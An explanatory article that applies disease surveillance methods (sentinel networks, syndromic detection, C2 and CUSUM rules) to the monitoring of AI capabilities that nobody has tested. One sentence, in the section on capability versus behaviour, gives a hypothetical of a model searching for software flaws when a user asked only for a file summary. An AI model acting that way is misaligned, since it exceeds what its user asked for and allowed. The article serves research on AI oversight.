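# Sentinel and syndromic disease surveillance as models for monitoring AI capabilities

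## Disease surveillance and the problem of unanticipated AI capabilities

Public health surveillance is the ongoing, systematic collection and analysis of health data to prevent and control disease. Health departments use it to learn how much illness is normal in a place and to notice when the amount changes. Hall, Correa and colleagues reviewed the definition for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in *Lexicon, Definitions, and Conceptual Framework for Public Health Surveillance* and emphasized the purpose of surveillance. The same hospital records can be used for research, to produce general knowledge, or for surveillance, to produce information that somebody will use to control a health problem.

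Sentinel surveillance closely and repeatedly measures chosen, known conditions at a limited set of selected sites, such as a group of clinics that regularly sends in specimens from influenza patients. Syndromic surveillance continuously monitors signs that precede diagnosis, such as complaints of fever or absences from school, to detect outbreaks before anyone knows their cause. People who track the progress of artificial intelligence face a similar problem, because they can test a model closely on tasks they picked in advance, but the model may also become good at something nobody thought to test.

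### The basic terms, applied to an invented outbreak

In a hypothetical town of 50,000 people, the health department receives about three reports of salmonellosis, a bacterial gut infection, in an ordinary week. One week in June, a bakery sells custard slices contaminated with salmonella, and people fall ill.

A health department can learn about cases of a disease passively or actively. In passive surveillance, it waits for doctors and laboratories to send in reports, which the law requires for certain diseases. In active surveillance, its staff look for cases by telephoning clinics, asking about every patient with matching symptoms, and then asking those patients where they ate. *Surveillance*, a textbook chapter by Johnson and Bovbjerg, illustrates the active method with a restaurant outbreak.

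Passive collection is cheap but misses many cases. CDC's *Enhancing Surveillance* gives estimates of completeness from 6% to 90% for many common notifiable diseases (those that doctors must report). Active collection usually finds more cases but costs more. German, Lee and colleagues, in *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems*, describe a Kentucky programme that solicited reports of hepatitis A in 1983. Its direct costs were $3,764 for personnel and $535 for telephone calls, and it found nine cases that passive reporting would have missed, at roughly $480 per extra case. Preventive treatment of those patients' contacts averted an estimated seven further infections.

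Before the department in the invented town can count anything, it needs a case definition, the stated criteria for counting an event as an instance of a condition. It might call a case "confirmed" if a laboratory grows *Salmonella* from a patient's stool, and "probable" if a person with fever and diarrhoea ate the same food as a confirmed patient. Without a shared definition, one clinic would report every upset stomach and another only its hospital admissions, and the difference in their counts would look like a difference in how common the disease was.

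The three reports a week are the baseline, the level the department expects when nothing unusual is happening. For some diseases the baseline is zero, so very few cases are enough to act on. Johnson and Bovbjerg describe how six cases of meningococcal meningitis at Oregon State University over several weeks in 2017 and 2018 led the university to require students aged 25 and younger to be vaccinated before registering for classes.

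A signal is a departure from the baseline large enough to flag for investigation. Suppose the department flags any week with seven or more reports (real systems use more elaborate statistics). The week of the custard slices brings 20, which is a signal but not yet an outbreak. Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues state in *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks* that a statistical deviation can justify an investigation but does not define an outbreak. The 20 reports might come from a laboratory that has just adopted a better test, or from a clinic that has cleared a backlog of paperwork. Investigators often begin by looking for such artefacts.

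Confirmation is the specific test or investigation that establishes what caused the signal. In the town, laboratory cultures find *Salmonella* in 16 of the 20 patients, and the other four have norovirus. Interviews lead the staff to the bakery. This step still requires some judgement. Buehler and colleagues note that health officials decide whether an outbreak exists based partly on the severity of the disease, their confidence in the diagnosis and their resources for responding.

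Counts also need a denominator. In August a fair doubles the number of people in the town for a week, and the department receives six reports. That is twice the usual count but the usual rate, because exposure, the amount of opportunity for an event to occur, has doubled as well. (Epidemiologists also use "exposure" for a person's contact with a germ. For monitoring, the denominator is the sense that matters.)

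Two measures describe how well such a system works. Sensitivity is the share of real events that it detects, and positive predictive value is the share of its signals that turn out to be real events. Both apply to single cases as well as to whole outbreaks. After the June signal the staff telephone every clinic and find 24 further cases of salmonellosis that no doctor had reported. If *A* is the number of real cases reported, *B* the number of mistaken reports and *C* the number of real cases missed, then:

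- Sensitivity = *A* / (*A* + *C*) = 16 / (16 + 24) = 40%
- Positive predictive value = *A* / (*A* + *B*) = 16 / (16 + 4) = 80%

The department knows *C* only because its staff looked beyond the ordinary passive reports, which could not have shown how many cases they missed. Low sensitivity is tolerable for some purposes. German and colleagues point out that a system that misses many cases can still follow a trend as long as the share it misses stays about the same.

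Sensitivity and positive predictive value can also be calculated for whole outbreaks. Over five years, the threshold of seven reports produces 12 signals, of which three are real outbreaks. A later search of hospital records finds a fourth outbreak that peaked at six reports. Sensitivity is 3/4, or 75%, and positive predictive value is 3/12, or 25%. If the department lowers the threshold to six, it catches all four outbreaks but has to investigate 26 signals, and positive predictive value falls to about 15%. Buehler and colleagues observe that improving one measure without worsening the other requires changing the system in some way, for instance by adding a new type of data or a better detection method. They also warn that as long as a terrorist attack with a disease agent is extremely unlikely, a system built to detect one will have a positive predictive value near zero, and whoever runs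 it will have to accept false alarms.

### What AI monitors can miss

A capability domain is a class of tasks, such as cyber attack or mathematics, in which monitors track AI performance as a unit. No one can test a model in every domain, because tests cost money to write and run, and someone must first decide what is worth testing. The tested domains are therefore a nonrandom sample.

This matters more because AI systems improve unevenly. A system can improve greatly at some tasks and little at others that seem similar, so progress in mathematics does not necessarily imply progress elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, notes that AI systems have achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still fail at some seemingly simple tasks. It also describes an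 "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. Even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why their models acquire new capabilities.

An untested domain produces no data, and monitors can easily mistake that for an absence of change. Buehler and colleagues set a standard for this in public health. Before officials cite a system's lack of findings to reassure people, there should be evidence that the system can detect outbreaks of the kind and size they are ruling out. By that standard, good test results on cyberattacks and biology offer little reassurance about persuasion, for example, if no one has tested persuasion.

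A monitor might want to know about a model's capabilities, its behaviour, or the incidents it is involved in, and these are easy to confuse. A capability is something the model can do, given a serious effort to bring the ability out, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a company's software. It exists whether or not anyone uses it. Behaviour is what the model tends to do, including whether it goes looking for flaws when a user has asked only for a summary of some files. An incident is an event in which harm results, such as somebody breaking into the company's servers with the model's help.

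The distinction matters because evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. A capability can exist for months without an incident because safeguards hold or because no one with bad intentions has tried to use it. Incidents can multiply without any new capability if the number of users doubles. A model that habitually refuses a certain kind of request will look less capable than it is. Epidemiologists make similar distinctions. For heart disease, German and colleagues distinguish tobacco use, cholesterol levels, heart attacks and deaths as possible targets for surveillance, each of which requires different data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that systematic data on how common and how severe AI-related harms are remain limited for most risks. Databases of AI incidents exist, but counting incidents is a poor substitute for measuring capability.

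Monitors' ignorance of capabilities also varies in degree. It is mildest in a known domain that has a test, such as mathematics, where monitors are unsure only about how good the test is and how well the testers ran it.

In the next case, people know what they want to measure but lack a usable test. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) gives robotics as an example. Capable robots would clearly matter for jobs and military power, but progress is hard to measure because physical conditions vary between laboratories, experiments are expensive, and the hardware breaks. Amazon's annual contest in picking and stowing items on shelves provided a public measure of progress from 2015 to 2017, but the company then retired it, apparently because progress had been disappointing.

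The hardest grade is a domain that nobody has thought of. Hall and colleagues include the public health equivalent in their list of ways surveillance can fail: a potential for substantial threat where "what needs to be measured is not known". No one can give a current example, because naming the domain would move it into the previous grade. The lists do grow, though. US authorities review the list of notifiable conditions every year or so, and in 2016 they added Zika virus and its associated congenital conditions.

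How often AI will produce surprises of this last kind is debatable. Whittlestone and Clark thought that the technologies with the greatest effect on society "will not come from nowhere". They wrote that face recognition and synthetic video caught governments off guard, although both had been in research and development for well over a decade. On this view, most surprises occur because no one was monitoring the research closely enough. They also cited "scaling laws", regularities that relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, as a sign that some future progress is predictable. But engineers set out to build face recognition, whereas a general-purpose model can acquire abilities that no one specifically aimed for. A smooth trend in overall performance does not show which particular task the next model will improve at. The difficulty developers reported in 2026 suggests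 that monitoring should make some provision for unimagined domains, even if neglected ones turn out to be more common.

People monitoring AI might be able to combine close watching of known, testable domains with looser watching for domains that have no test or that nobody has imagined, much as health departments combine sentinel and syndromic surveillance. Existing AI work that borrows from epidemiology deals mainly with incidents and harms, and the case for extending it to capabilities is mostly an argument by analogy. The strength of that argument depends on how well the two kinds of surveillance have performed in medicine and how closely AI resembles disease in the relevant respects.

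### An early case for government monitoring

Whittlestone and Clark made an early and detailed case that governments should build their own capacity to monitor AI. They did not propose disease surveillance as a model, and they mentioned health data only in passing, alongside inflation and road traffic, as something governments routinely track. They distinguished measurement, which gathers information to reduce uncertainty, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement over time to show changes. Their main example was bias in face recognition. In 2018, the Gender Shades project audited commercial systems once and found inconsistent performance across genders and skin types. A year later, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluated more than a hundred systems and found significant demographic disparities. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to turn such occasional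 audits into continuous monitoring.

They also wanted governments to watch less direct indicators, including the computing power developers use, the size of training datasets and the number of publications in a field, which might sometimes give earlier warning than performance scores. A footnote in their paper comes close to the paired design, in which monitoring supplies the signal and experts try to confirm it, as in the invented outbreak. They wrote that ad hoc groups of experts can be the best way to study a little-known area, but that governments will often recognise which areas need such a group only if continuous monitoring has first drawn attention to them or shown that measurable information is missing.

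Whittlestone and Clark predicted that the information gap between governments and the private sector would widen if governments did nothing, that new deployments would surprise policymakers, and that hurried lawmaking would follow. They also expected companies to fund measurement schemes that suited their commercial interests.

The nations at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, in the United Kingdom, mandated the series of reports that includes the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative to that report's advisory panel, but Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content. The series gives governments a shared account of the evidence, which they lacked in 2021. It only partly answers Whittlestone and Clark, who had complained that convening experts was too slow and had asked for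 continuous measurement, because it is still a synthesis that experts write at intervals.

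## Sentinel surveillance: watching known diseases at chosen sites

The health department in the invented town relied on reports from every doctor and laboratory in the area. A sentinel system uses fewer sources and requires more from each. *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (Jamison, Breman, Measham et al., 2006), a reference work on health policy, defines it as a system in which a prearranged sample of reporting sources agrees to report all cases of defined conditions. Those reports may indicate trends in the whole population.

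Notifiable-disease reporting has wider coverage than sentinel surveillance but misses many cases, and staff cannot easily tell whether a clinic that sent no forms had no cases or failed to report them. The organisers of a sentinel network know which clinics take part and can notice when one stops reporting. They can also request work that would be impractical for every doctor to do, such as swabbing some patients each week.

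Random population surveys reach people who never see a doctor, and if the sample is good, the results hold for the whole target population. But these surveys are slow and expensive. Many developing countries run their demographic and health surveys only every five years, and rare conditions require very large samples. A sentinel network can produce figures every week, although they cover only people who visit its sites.

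### The steps in an influenza network

Influenza surveillance offers well-documented examples. In France, general practitioners have reported to the Réseau Sentinelles ("sentinel network") since 1984. In the United States, CDC runs the Outpatient Influenza-like Illness Surveillance Network, or ILINet. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates laboratories in most countries through its Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System.

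Organisers begin by choosing sites, but the selection depends partly on who volunteers. Doctors in France's Réseau Sentinelles are unpaid volunteers and need not report every week. According to the network's annual report, *Bilan d'activité 2025*, 1,157 general practitioners had enrolled by January 2026, or 2.1% of those in private practice in mainland France, along with 127 paediatricians. Only 531 of the general practitioners reported during 2025, and about 303 did so in an average week. Volunteers may differ from their colleagues. A 2014 comparison found that participating doctors resembled French general practitioners as a whole in age and type of practice, but were more often men, worked more often in the south-east and saw slightly more patients. ILINet is much larger. According to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*, about 4,000 outpatient providers report to it each week, and providers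 reported more than 124 million patient visits in the 2024–25 season.

The next step is to define a case. French doctors count any patient with a sudden onset of fever, or a feeling of fever, together with respiratory signs. Until March 2020 they used a stricter definition of influenza-like illness, which required a temperature above 39°C and muscle aches. The network broadened it to cover several respiratory viruses, and its staff now reconstruct the old series from the new reports and warn readers to interpret the result cautiously. ILINet providers count patients with a temperature of at least 37.8°C and a cough or sore throat. Until 2021 they excluded patients whose symptoms had a known cause other than influenza. CDC then dropped that condition, so a patient with fever and cough from COVID-19 now counts. Changes like these can raise or lower the reported figures even when the amount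 of illness stays the same.

French doctors must also enter a "0" for any condition they did not see that week, so that the staff do not mistake a missing report for an absence of cases.

Counting symptoms does not identify the virus, so some of the doctors also take swabs. From late September to mid-April, participating French general practitioners swab the first two consenting patients under 65 whom they see each week with an acute respiratory infection, and the first two aged 65 or over. Paediatricians swab their first two. This rule leaves doctors little discretion. If they could choose freely, they would probably swab the sickest or most puzzling patients, and researchers would learn little about ordinary ones. In the 2025–26 season, doctors in the network and its partner organisations took 4,169 swabs.

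Laboratories could test 4,152 of these for five kinds of virus using PCR, a method that copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. About 26% of the specimens contained an influenza virus, and 60% contained at least one of the five kinds.

The meaning of a laboratory result depends on how the laboratory got the specimen. CDC collects data from about 300 clinical laboratories and 100 public health laboratories. Clinical laboratories mostly test patients for diagnosis, and the share of their tests that are positive is a useful guide to the timing and intensity of an influenza season. Public health laboratories often receive specimens that have already tested positive elsewhere. Testing these specimens is an efficient way to learn which types of influenza are circulating, but it makes the share of positive tests a poor measure of how common influenza is.

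National laboratories also contribute to the WHO system. *In Memoriam*, a 2026 tribute to the influenza scientist Nancy Cox, counts more than 160 National Influenza Centres in 136 countries. These centres collect specimens and do preliminary analysis. WHO also lists seven Collaborating Centres and four Essential Regulatory Laboratories. The system tracks how influenza viruses evolve and helps select the strains for each year's vaccine. Coverage is still uneven. WHO reports that 35 countries in its African region have established influenza sentinel surveillance.

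The last step is to estimate a trend. French doctors reported 21,899 acute respiratory infections over the 2025–26 winter season. From these reports, the staff estimated 4.17 million consultations with general practitioners nationally (95% confidence interval 4.11 to 4.24 million). They then combined the weekly estimates with the weekly share of swabs positive for influenza, adjusting for region and age, to estimate about 1.17 million influenza consultations. The epidemic lasted ten weeks and peaked in late December. The narrow confidence interval suggests that chance variation was small, but it would not reveal a bias that the volunteer doctors shared.

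ILINet staff compare each week's share of visits for influenza-like illness with a baseline. To set the baseline, they average the share over weeks with little influenza in the past three seasons and add two standard deviations (a measure of how much the weekly figures vary). The national baseline for 2025–26 was 3.1% of visits. In CDC's *Percentage of Visits for Influenza-Like-Illness Reported by ILINet 2025-2026 Season*, the share rises from 1.6% at the start of October to about 3% at the end of November. Recent weeks are provisional, so a week first reported just below the baseline can cross it after revision. An earlier edition of the same table listed 68,779 visits for influenza-like illness in the last week of November, and late reports raised the count to 70,418.

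### The chance of detecting at least one case

Trends in a common disease are what these networks measure best. Detecting a rare or new disease is harder, and a simple formula shows how much harder. Suppose that each case has the same probability *p* that someone samples and tests it, independently of the others. The system misses any one case with probability 1 − *p*, and misses all *N* cases with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. Therefore:

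Probability of at least one detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is 0.002, or two cases in a thousand, an outbreak of 1,000 cases gives about an 86% chance of at least one detection. A 95% chance requires about 1,500 cases. In general, when *p* is small, a 95% chance requires about 3/*p* cases.

| Cases (*N*) | *p* = 0.002 | *p* = 0.001 | *p* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 10% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 63% | 0% |
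| 1,500 | 95% | 78% | 0% |
| 3,000 | over 99% | 95% | 0% |

The French figures put *p* at roughly 0.001, which is 4,152 tested specimens divided by 4.17 million consultations. This is slightly too high, because some specimens came from paediatricians, whose consultations are not in the denominator. If a new virus caused similar symptoms, about 3,000 infected people would have to see their general practitioners before the network had a 95% chance of swabbing at least one of them. If only one infected person in three saw a doctor, that would mean about 9,000 infections.

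The formula is optimistic in some respects. Cases are not independent, since people infect their families and neighbours, who tend to use the same clinic. The network is less likely to detect an outbreak of 1,000 cases in a town without a participating doctor than 1,000 cases scattered across France. The value of *p* also varies. A French doctor who takes at most two swabs per age group will test most eligible patients in a quiet week but only a small fraction at the height of an epidemic.

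The last column of the table is more important. Where *p* is zero, the network cannot detect an outbreak, however large it becomes. Seven French departments had no participating general practitioner in 2025, and the network's doctors take no swabs for respiratory viruses between mid-April and late September. *p* is also zero for a disease that does not meet the case definition or for which the laboratory has no test that reacts to it. Taking more swabs from the same patients and running the same tests would not close any of these gaps.

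The same calculation applies inside the laboratory. *Influenza Virus Surveillance from the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*, a history of surveillance in New York State, tracks how often the state's laboratories met a US goal of at least 137 specimens for "situational awareness". With 137 influenza-positive specimens drawn at random, a laboratory has a 95% chance of including any given variety that makes up about 2.2% of circulating viruses, but it will probably miss one that makes up 0.1%.

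### Representative sites and high-risk sites

Organisers can spread sites so that the patients resemble the population, or place them where they expect a disease to appear first. Suppose a health agency can test two cases in a thousand nationwide. If it moved all its sites to one province with a tenth of the population, perhaps because the province has a large port, *p* would rise from 0.002 to 0.02 there and fall to zero everywhere else.

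If an outbreak begins in the port province, the concentrated sites have an 87% chance of detecting it by the hundredth case, compared with 18% for the evenly spread sites. If it begins elsewhere, the concentrated sites can't detect it until it reaches the province. If the agency wants to detect outbreaks by the hundredth case, it should therefore concentrate its sites only if it thinks the chance of an outbreak beginning in the port province is more than about 21%. If detection by the thousandth case is soon enough, the evenly spread sites succeed 86% of the time, and concentrating makes sense only if the agency is almost certain where the outbreak will begin.

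Representative sites also let staff estimate how common a disease is in the whole population, as the French network does when it estimates 4.17 million consultations from 21,899 reports. High-risk sites don't allow this, because the rate among port workers may be a poor guide to the rate among farmers, but they can still show whether the disease is increasing among the people they cover. If a disease would almost certainly reach the port first, repeated negative results there are better evidence of its absence than a few negative results from around the country.

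The organisers of the US military's influenza network chose its sites deliberately, though not only for high risk. *Relevance and Comparability of Global Laboratory Molecular Detection of Influenza* describes sites in more than 30 countries, including several near national borders that help the network capture genetically diverse viruses. Many of the patients are service members, who are healthier and more often vaccinated than most people. Between October 2025 and January 2026, influenza A predominated in both the military and WHO data. But the share of tests that were positive was highest in Asia and the Middle East in the military data, and in Asia and Europe in the WHO data. A network of selected sites may therefore be more reliable for showing which viruses are circulating than for showing how common influenza is in each region.

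### Whether sentinel systems detect only known diseases

*Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* warns that sentinel surveillance may be insensitive to rare events such as the early emergence of a new disease, and the formula supports this. But two episodes suggest that a sentinel system can find something its organisers didn't already know about, even though they fix the case definition and the tests in advance.

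The first began in southern California in the spring of 2009. Laboratories usually test a specimen first for any influenza A virus and then for known subtypes such as H1N1 or H3N2, which are named after two proteins on the surface of the virus. A specimen that is positive for influenza A but negative for every subtype tested is called "unsubtypable".

CDC's *Swine Influenza A (H1N1) Infection in Two Children* (2009) describes how two such specimens reached its laboratory. A ten-year-old boy in San Diego County fell ill on 30 March. His clinic swabbed him as part of a study of an experimental diagnostic device, which detected influenza A but none of the three human subtypes it could identify. The clinic's protocol required sending the specimen to reference laboratories, which could not subtype it either. CDC received it on 14 April and identified a swine influenza virus. A nine-year-old girl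 in neighbouring Imperial County had fallen ill on 28 March and visited a clinic that belonged to an influenza surveillance project. The Naval Health Research Center in San Diego forwarded her specimen as unsubtypable, and CDC identified a closely related virus on 17 April. Neither child had been in contact with pigs, and investigators found no link between the two children. The virus had a combination of genes that no one had previously reported in pigs or people, and it went on to cause the 2009 influenza pandemic.

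Sentinel surveillance was only partly responsible for detecting the two cases. The girl's specimen came through a surveillance project, but the boy's came from a device study that happened to be running at his clinic. In both cases, the test could return an unexpected result and a laboratory passed the specimen on. US rules also helped, because human infection with a novel influenza A virus, including one that standard methods cannot subtype, has been notifiable since 2007.

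Routine influenza counts gave no warning, because activity was declining in both counties and across California when the children fell ill. Several of their relatives had similar symptoms, including the girl's cousin, who fell ill three days before her, but no one swabbed them at the time. Since two children with no known connection had the virus, it had probably infected many other people already. CDC also noted that the United States had no formal national system for monitoring influenza viruses in pigs and that a pilot programme had only recently begun, so officials could not say whether the virus was circulating in American herds.

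After the discovery, California's health department used the odd result to define cases. It counted a patient as a "probable" case if a laboratory found an influenza A virus that it could not subtype as H1 or H3, NEJM Clinician reported. Doctors could therefore report a patient without waiting for CDC's specific test. By 17 May, the department knew of 30 people who had spent at least a day in hospital with confirmed or probable infection.

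The other episode involved COVID-19. A widely used PCR test called TaqPath targets the virus's N, ORF1ab and S genes. The Alpha variant, which spread through England in late 2020, lacks a short stretch of the S gene, so the test detected only the other two genes and still gave a correct positive result. Laboratories call the missing S signal S-gene target failure. They usually count it only when the N and ORF1ab signals appear within 30 rounds of copying, because a specimen with very little virus can lose one signal by chance.

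In England, researchers first found Alpha by reading whole viral genomes, not through S-gene target failure, according to *Spatio-temporal surveillance and early detection of SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern*. The variant appeared in data from Kent dated 20 September 2020. The failures were useful for tracking it. Judging by them, Alpha accounted for about 5% of cases at the beginning of November and more than 95% by the end of January. Sequencing could not have shown this as quickly. *Enhancing epidemiological surveillance of the emergence of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant* puts its delay at 8 to 14 days and notes that English laboratories sequenced only about 10% of positive specimens. In Switzerland and Liechtenstein, however, *S-Gene Target Failure as an Effective Tool* reports that the missing signal gave one large group of laboratories its first sign of a new variant.

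Researchers in Portugal checked how reliable the sign was. *Tracking SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 dissemination* (B.1.1.7 is Alpha's technical name) covers 36,651 positive tests from one private laboratory, of which 3,367, or 9.2%, showed the failure. Of the 86 specimens with the failure that the researchers sequenced, 79 were Alpha, a positive predictive value of 92%. Unexpectedly, they also found tests in which the S signal appeared, but late.

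That value would have been lower earlier in the epidemic. *Comparison and Sensitivity Evaluation of Three Different Commercial Real-Time Quantitative PCR Kits* notes that 1–5% of sequenced specimens already had the deletion or the failure before Alpha emerged. If 3% of other viruses also produce the failure, Alpha accounts for only about a quarter of failures when it makes up 1% of infections, but 97% when it makes up half. This kind of anomaly is therefore weakest as evidence when a new variant is rare, which is when early warning would be most useful.

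It also depends on luck, because a variant that arose among viruses with the same S-gene result would have left no trace in these data. Delta lacked the deletion, so its S gene gave a normal signal. By spring 2021 Alpha was so common in England that a normal signal had become unusual, and health officials used it as a sign of Delta. The S-gene signal disappeared again with BA.1, the first form of Omicron, and returned with its successor, BA.2.

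How laboratories store a result also affects what they can learn from it. In South Africa, the TaqPath software recorded a missing S gene signal as a Ct value of zero, according to *How South Africa Used National Cycle Threshold (Ct) Values*. This value is normally the number of rounds of copying before the virus becomes detectable, so a low number means a lot of virus. An analyst who did not know about the zeros might have read the falling median as a sign of stronger infections, when the test was not detecting the S gene.

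A specific test can thus reveal something new if it detects one part of it but not another, and if the laboratory records the mismatch and passes the specimen to someone who can explain it. If the laboratories had kept only "influenza A: positive" or "COVID-19: positive", they would have lost the clue, much as an AI test that records only a final score can hide an unusual way of reaching it. Following up mismatches need not be very expensive. French laboratories recorded 56 influenza A viruses without a subtype in the 2025–26 season, about 5% of the influenza viruses they found. Most such results probably have ordinary explanations, such as too little virus in the specimen.

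This works only for relatives of known diseases. The 2009 virus was still an influenza A virus, and Alpha was still the virus that causes COVID-19. A wholly unfamiliar virus would probably have tested negative on every test, and negative results are common. About 40% of the French specimens contained none of the five kinds of virus, even though every patient had met the case definition. Some of those patients could have had a new disease, and no one would know unless the laboratory stored the specimens and tested them again later, as researchers in the Seattle Flu Study did.

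## Syndromic surveillance: detecting outbreaks from nonspecific signs

Syndromic surveillance uses signs such as fever, medicine purchases and missed work. A patient with an unfamiliar virus may show these signs even though he tests negative for everything the laboratory can detect. Buehler and colleagues distinguish syndromic from traditional surveillance by the kind of data it uses. A laboratory contributes to traditional surveillance when it reports a confirmed *Salmonella* infection, and to syndromic surveillance when it reports how many stool tests doctors ordered that day. The count is useful because orders may jump before any results are available.

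CDC's *Syndromic Surveillance* (2004), the proceedings of a national conference, lists many other sources, including ambulance calls, poison-centre calls, school and work absences, sales of over-the-counter medicines, and sick or dead animals. Several of these don't record symptoms, so the name "syndromic" is imprecise.

The case for syndromic surveillance is mainly that it can detect outbreaks earlier. People usually feel ill, stay at home and treat themselves for some days before a doctor makes a firm diagnosis. The standard example is Milwaukee in 1993, where the parasite *Cryptosporidium* in the water supply made more than 400,000 people ill. *Syndromic Surveillance*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that sales of antidiarrhoeal medicines had more than tripled weeks before health officials knew of the outbreak. Interest in such systems grew quickly after the terrorist attacks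 and anthrax letters of 2001.

Doctors also use syndromes to find single cases of a known disease. Acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden weakness that leaves the limbs limp, is uncommon and serious, so health officials can investigate every case as possible polio. This is closer to sentinel surveillance, because the organisers chose the syndrome with one disease in mind. Fever and cough are so common that officials learn almost nothing from a single case and have to look for changes in the number of cases. Buehler and colleagues therefore do not expect syndromic surveillance for terrorism to find single cases or small outbreaks.

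### From a chief complaint to an investigation

New York City's health department has collected data from emergency departments since November 2001. *Syndromic Surveillance in Public Health Practice, New York City* (Heffernan, Mostashari and colleagues) describes the first year, when 39 departments sent records of 2.5 million visits.

Suppose a man of 34 arrives at one of these departments at nine on a Tuesday evening. A triage nurse, who decides how urgently each patient needs care, enters his chief complaint, his own account of what is wrong, as "vomitting and diarrhea since am". After midnight the hospital sends the city a file of the day's visits, with each patient's age, sex, home ZIP code, time of arrival and complaint. An analyst retrieves the files on Wednesday morning and calls any hospital whose file has not arrived by ten o'clock.

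A program then searches each complaint for words, abbreviations and common misspellings, and assigns the visit to one syndrome. If a complaint fits several, the program follows a fixed order in which diarrhoea comes before fever and fever before vomiting, so the man counts as a case of diarrhoea and not of vomiting. Such programs make mistakes; New York's, for example, sometimes read "denies fever" as fever. About 4% of complaints there were also blank or uninformative, such as "EVAL". Other programs use linguistic rules or statistical models instead of keywords, and *Chief complaint classification with recurrent neural networks* (2018) explores a type of machine-learning model for this task.

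Next, the software compares the ratio of diarrhoea visits to other visits over the last one, two and three days with the same ratio over a two-week baseline. Dividing by other visits adjusts for busy days, when more patients of every kind come in. The software also looks for clusters by hospital and by home ZIP code. It compares each area with its own history, because people in some parts of the city use emergency departments more than others.

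If there is a signal, staff read the list of patients, correct coding errors and call the hospitals with the most excess cases. They may ask for the complaints recorded since midnight to see whether the increase is continuing. If they are still concerned, they review medical charts and interview patients.

Buehler and colleagues measure a system's timeliness as the time between exposure to the germ and the start of a public health intervention, with ten milestones along the way. The right-hand column shows these milestones for the invented patient.

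| Milestone | Invented patient |
|---|---|
| Exposure to the germ | Sunday, 8 p.m. |
| Symptoms begin | Tuesday, 7 a.m. |
| Patient does something a system can record | Tuesday, 9 p.m., arrives at the hospital |
| Data provider records it | Tuesday, 9.10 p.m. |
| Data provider finishes processing | Wednesday, just after midnight |
| Health department receives the data | Wednesday morning |
| Staff apply detection software | Wednesday, late morning |
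| Software produces an alert | Wednesday, by 1 p.m. |
| Investigation begins | When staff decide to seek more data |
| Intervention begins | When officials have enough evidence to act |

Automation makes the middle of this sequence very fast, with only 16 hours between the man's arrival and the alert. The last two milestones depend on people, so better software does little to make them happen sooner.

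### Two rules for flagging a count

New York's software used a fairly elaborate statistical method. CDC's Early Aberration Reporting System, or EARS, includes a simpler rule, C2, which needs little past data. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* gives the formula. For a day *t* with *Y*(*t*) visits, the software calculates the mean and standard deviation of the seven daily counts from day *t* − 9 to day *t* − 3. Then:

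C2(*t*) = (*Y*(*t*) − mean) / standard deviation

A value above 3 is a signal. The baseline moves forward each day but leaves out the two days before the day being tested. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* calls this gap a "guard band". Without it, the first cases of an outbreak would immediately enter the baseline and make later cases look normal.

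Very small counts can inflate C2. If a syndrome produced no visits on six baseline days and one visit on the seventh, the standard deviation is 0.38, and two visits today give a C2 of 4.9. Analysts who tested C2 on New York data set a minimum standard deviation of 1, which reduces the value in this example to 1.9. They also adjusted for the total number of visits. According to *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, a longer baseline and separate baselines for weekends made little difference.

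C2 judges each day on its own. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from one day to the next. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of a baseline period, and let *z*(*t*) = (*Y*(*t*) − μ)/σ. The sum starts at zero and follows this recursion:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *z*(*t*) − *k*)

The allowance *k* is the excess, in standard deviations, that the analyst ignores each day. A signal occurs when *S*(*t*) exceeds a threshold *h*. Taking the maximum with zero keeps a run of quiet days from pushing *S*(*t*) below zero and hiding a later outbreak.

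Suppose that a hospital records 21, 17, 25, 19, 21, 16 and 21 diarrhoea visits over seven days, which gives a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 3. The next two days bring 20 visits each. An outbreak then begins on day 10 and adds a few patients a day. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4, the two rules give:

| Day | Visits | C2 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 26 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
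| 12 | 26 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 13 | 26 | 2.8 | 5.0 (signal) |
| 14 | 26 | 1.6 | 6.5 (signal) |

The CUSUM signals on day 13. C2 never signals, and its value drops on day 14 because its baseline now includes the early outbreak cases. In a sudden outbreak, C2 would signal first. If day 10 had brought 31 visits, C2 would have reached 3.7 and signaled that day, while the CUSUM would have reached only 3.2 and needed at least one more day. EARS also has a rule called C3, which adds up how far C2 exceeded 1 on each of the last three days and signals when the total is above 2. In the slow outbreak, C3 would have signaled on day 12.

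Issues in Science and Technology describes a simulation with a similar outcome. Researchers added extra cases to a hospital's records of flu-like symptoms and tested four detection methods on them. All four did equally well when the cases occurred within three days. When the cases were spread over nine days, the methods that combined several days' data did better.

### The number of false alarms

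Any of these rules will sometimes flag an ordinary week, and a health department applies them to many series at once. If a department watches 50 weekly series, such as ten syndromes in five districts, and each has a 1% chance of a false signal in any week, it will get about 26 false signals a year (50 × 52 × 0.01). If the system also detects one real outbreak, only one of the 27 signals is real, a positive predictive value of about 4%. The same arithmetic would apply to monitoring 50 series of AI usage data for unexplained changes.

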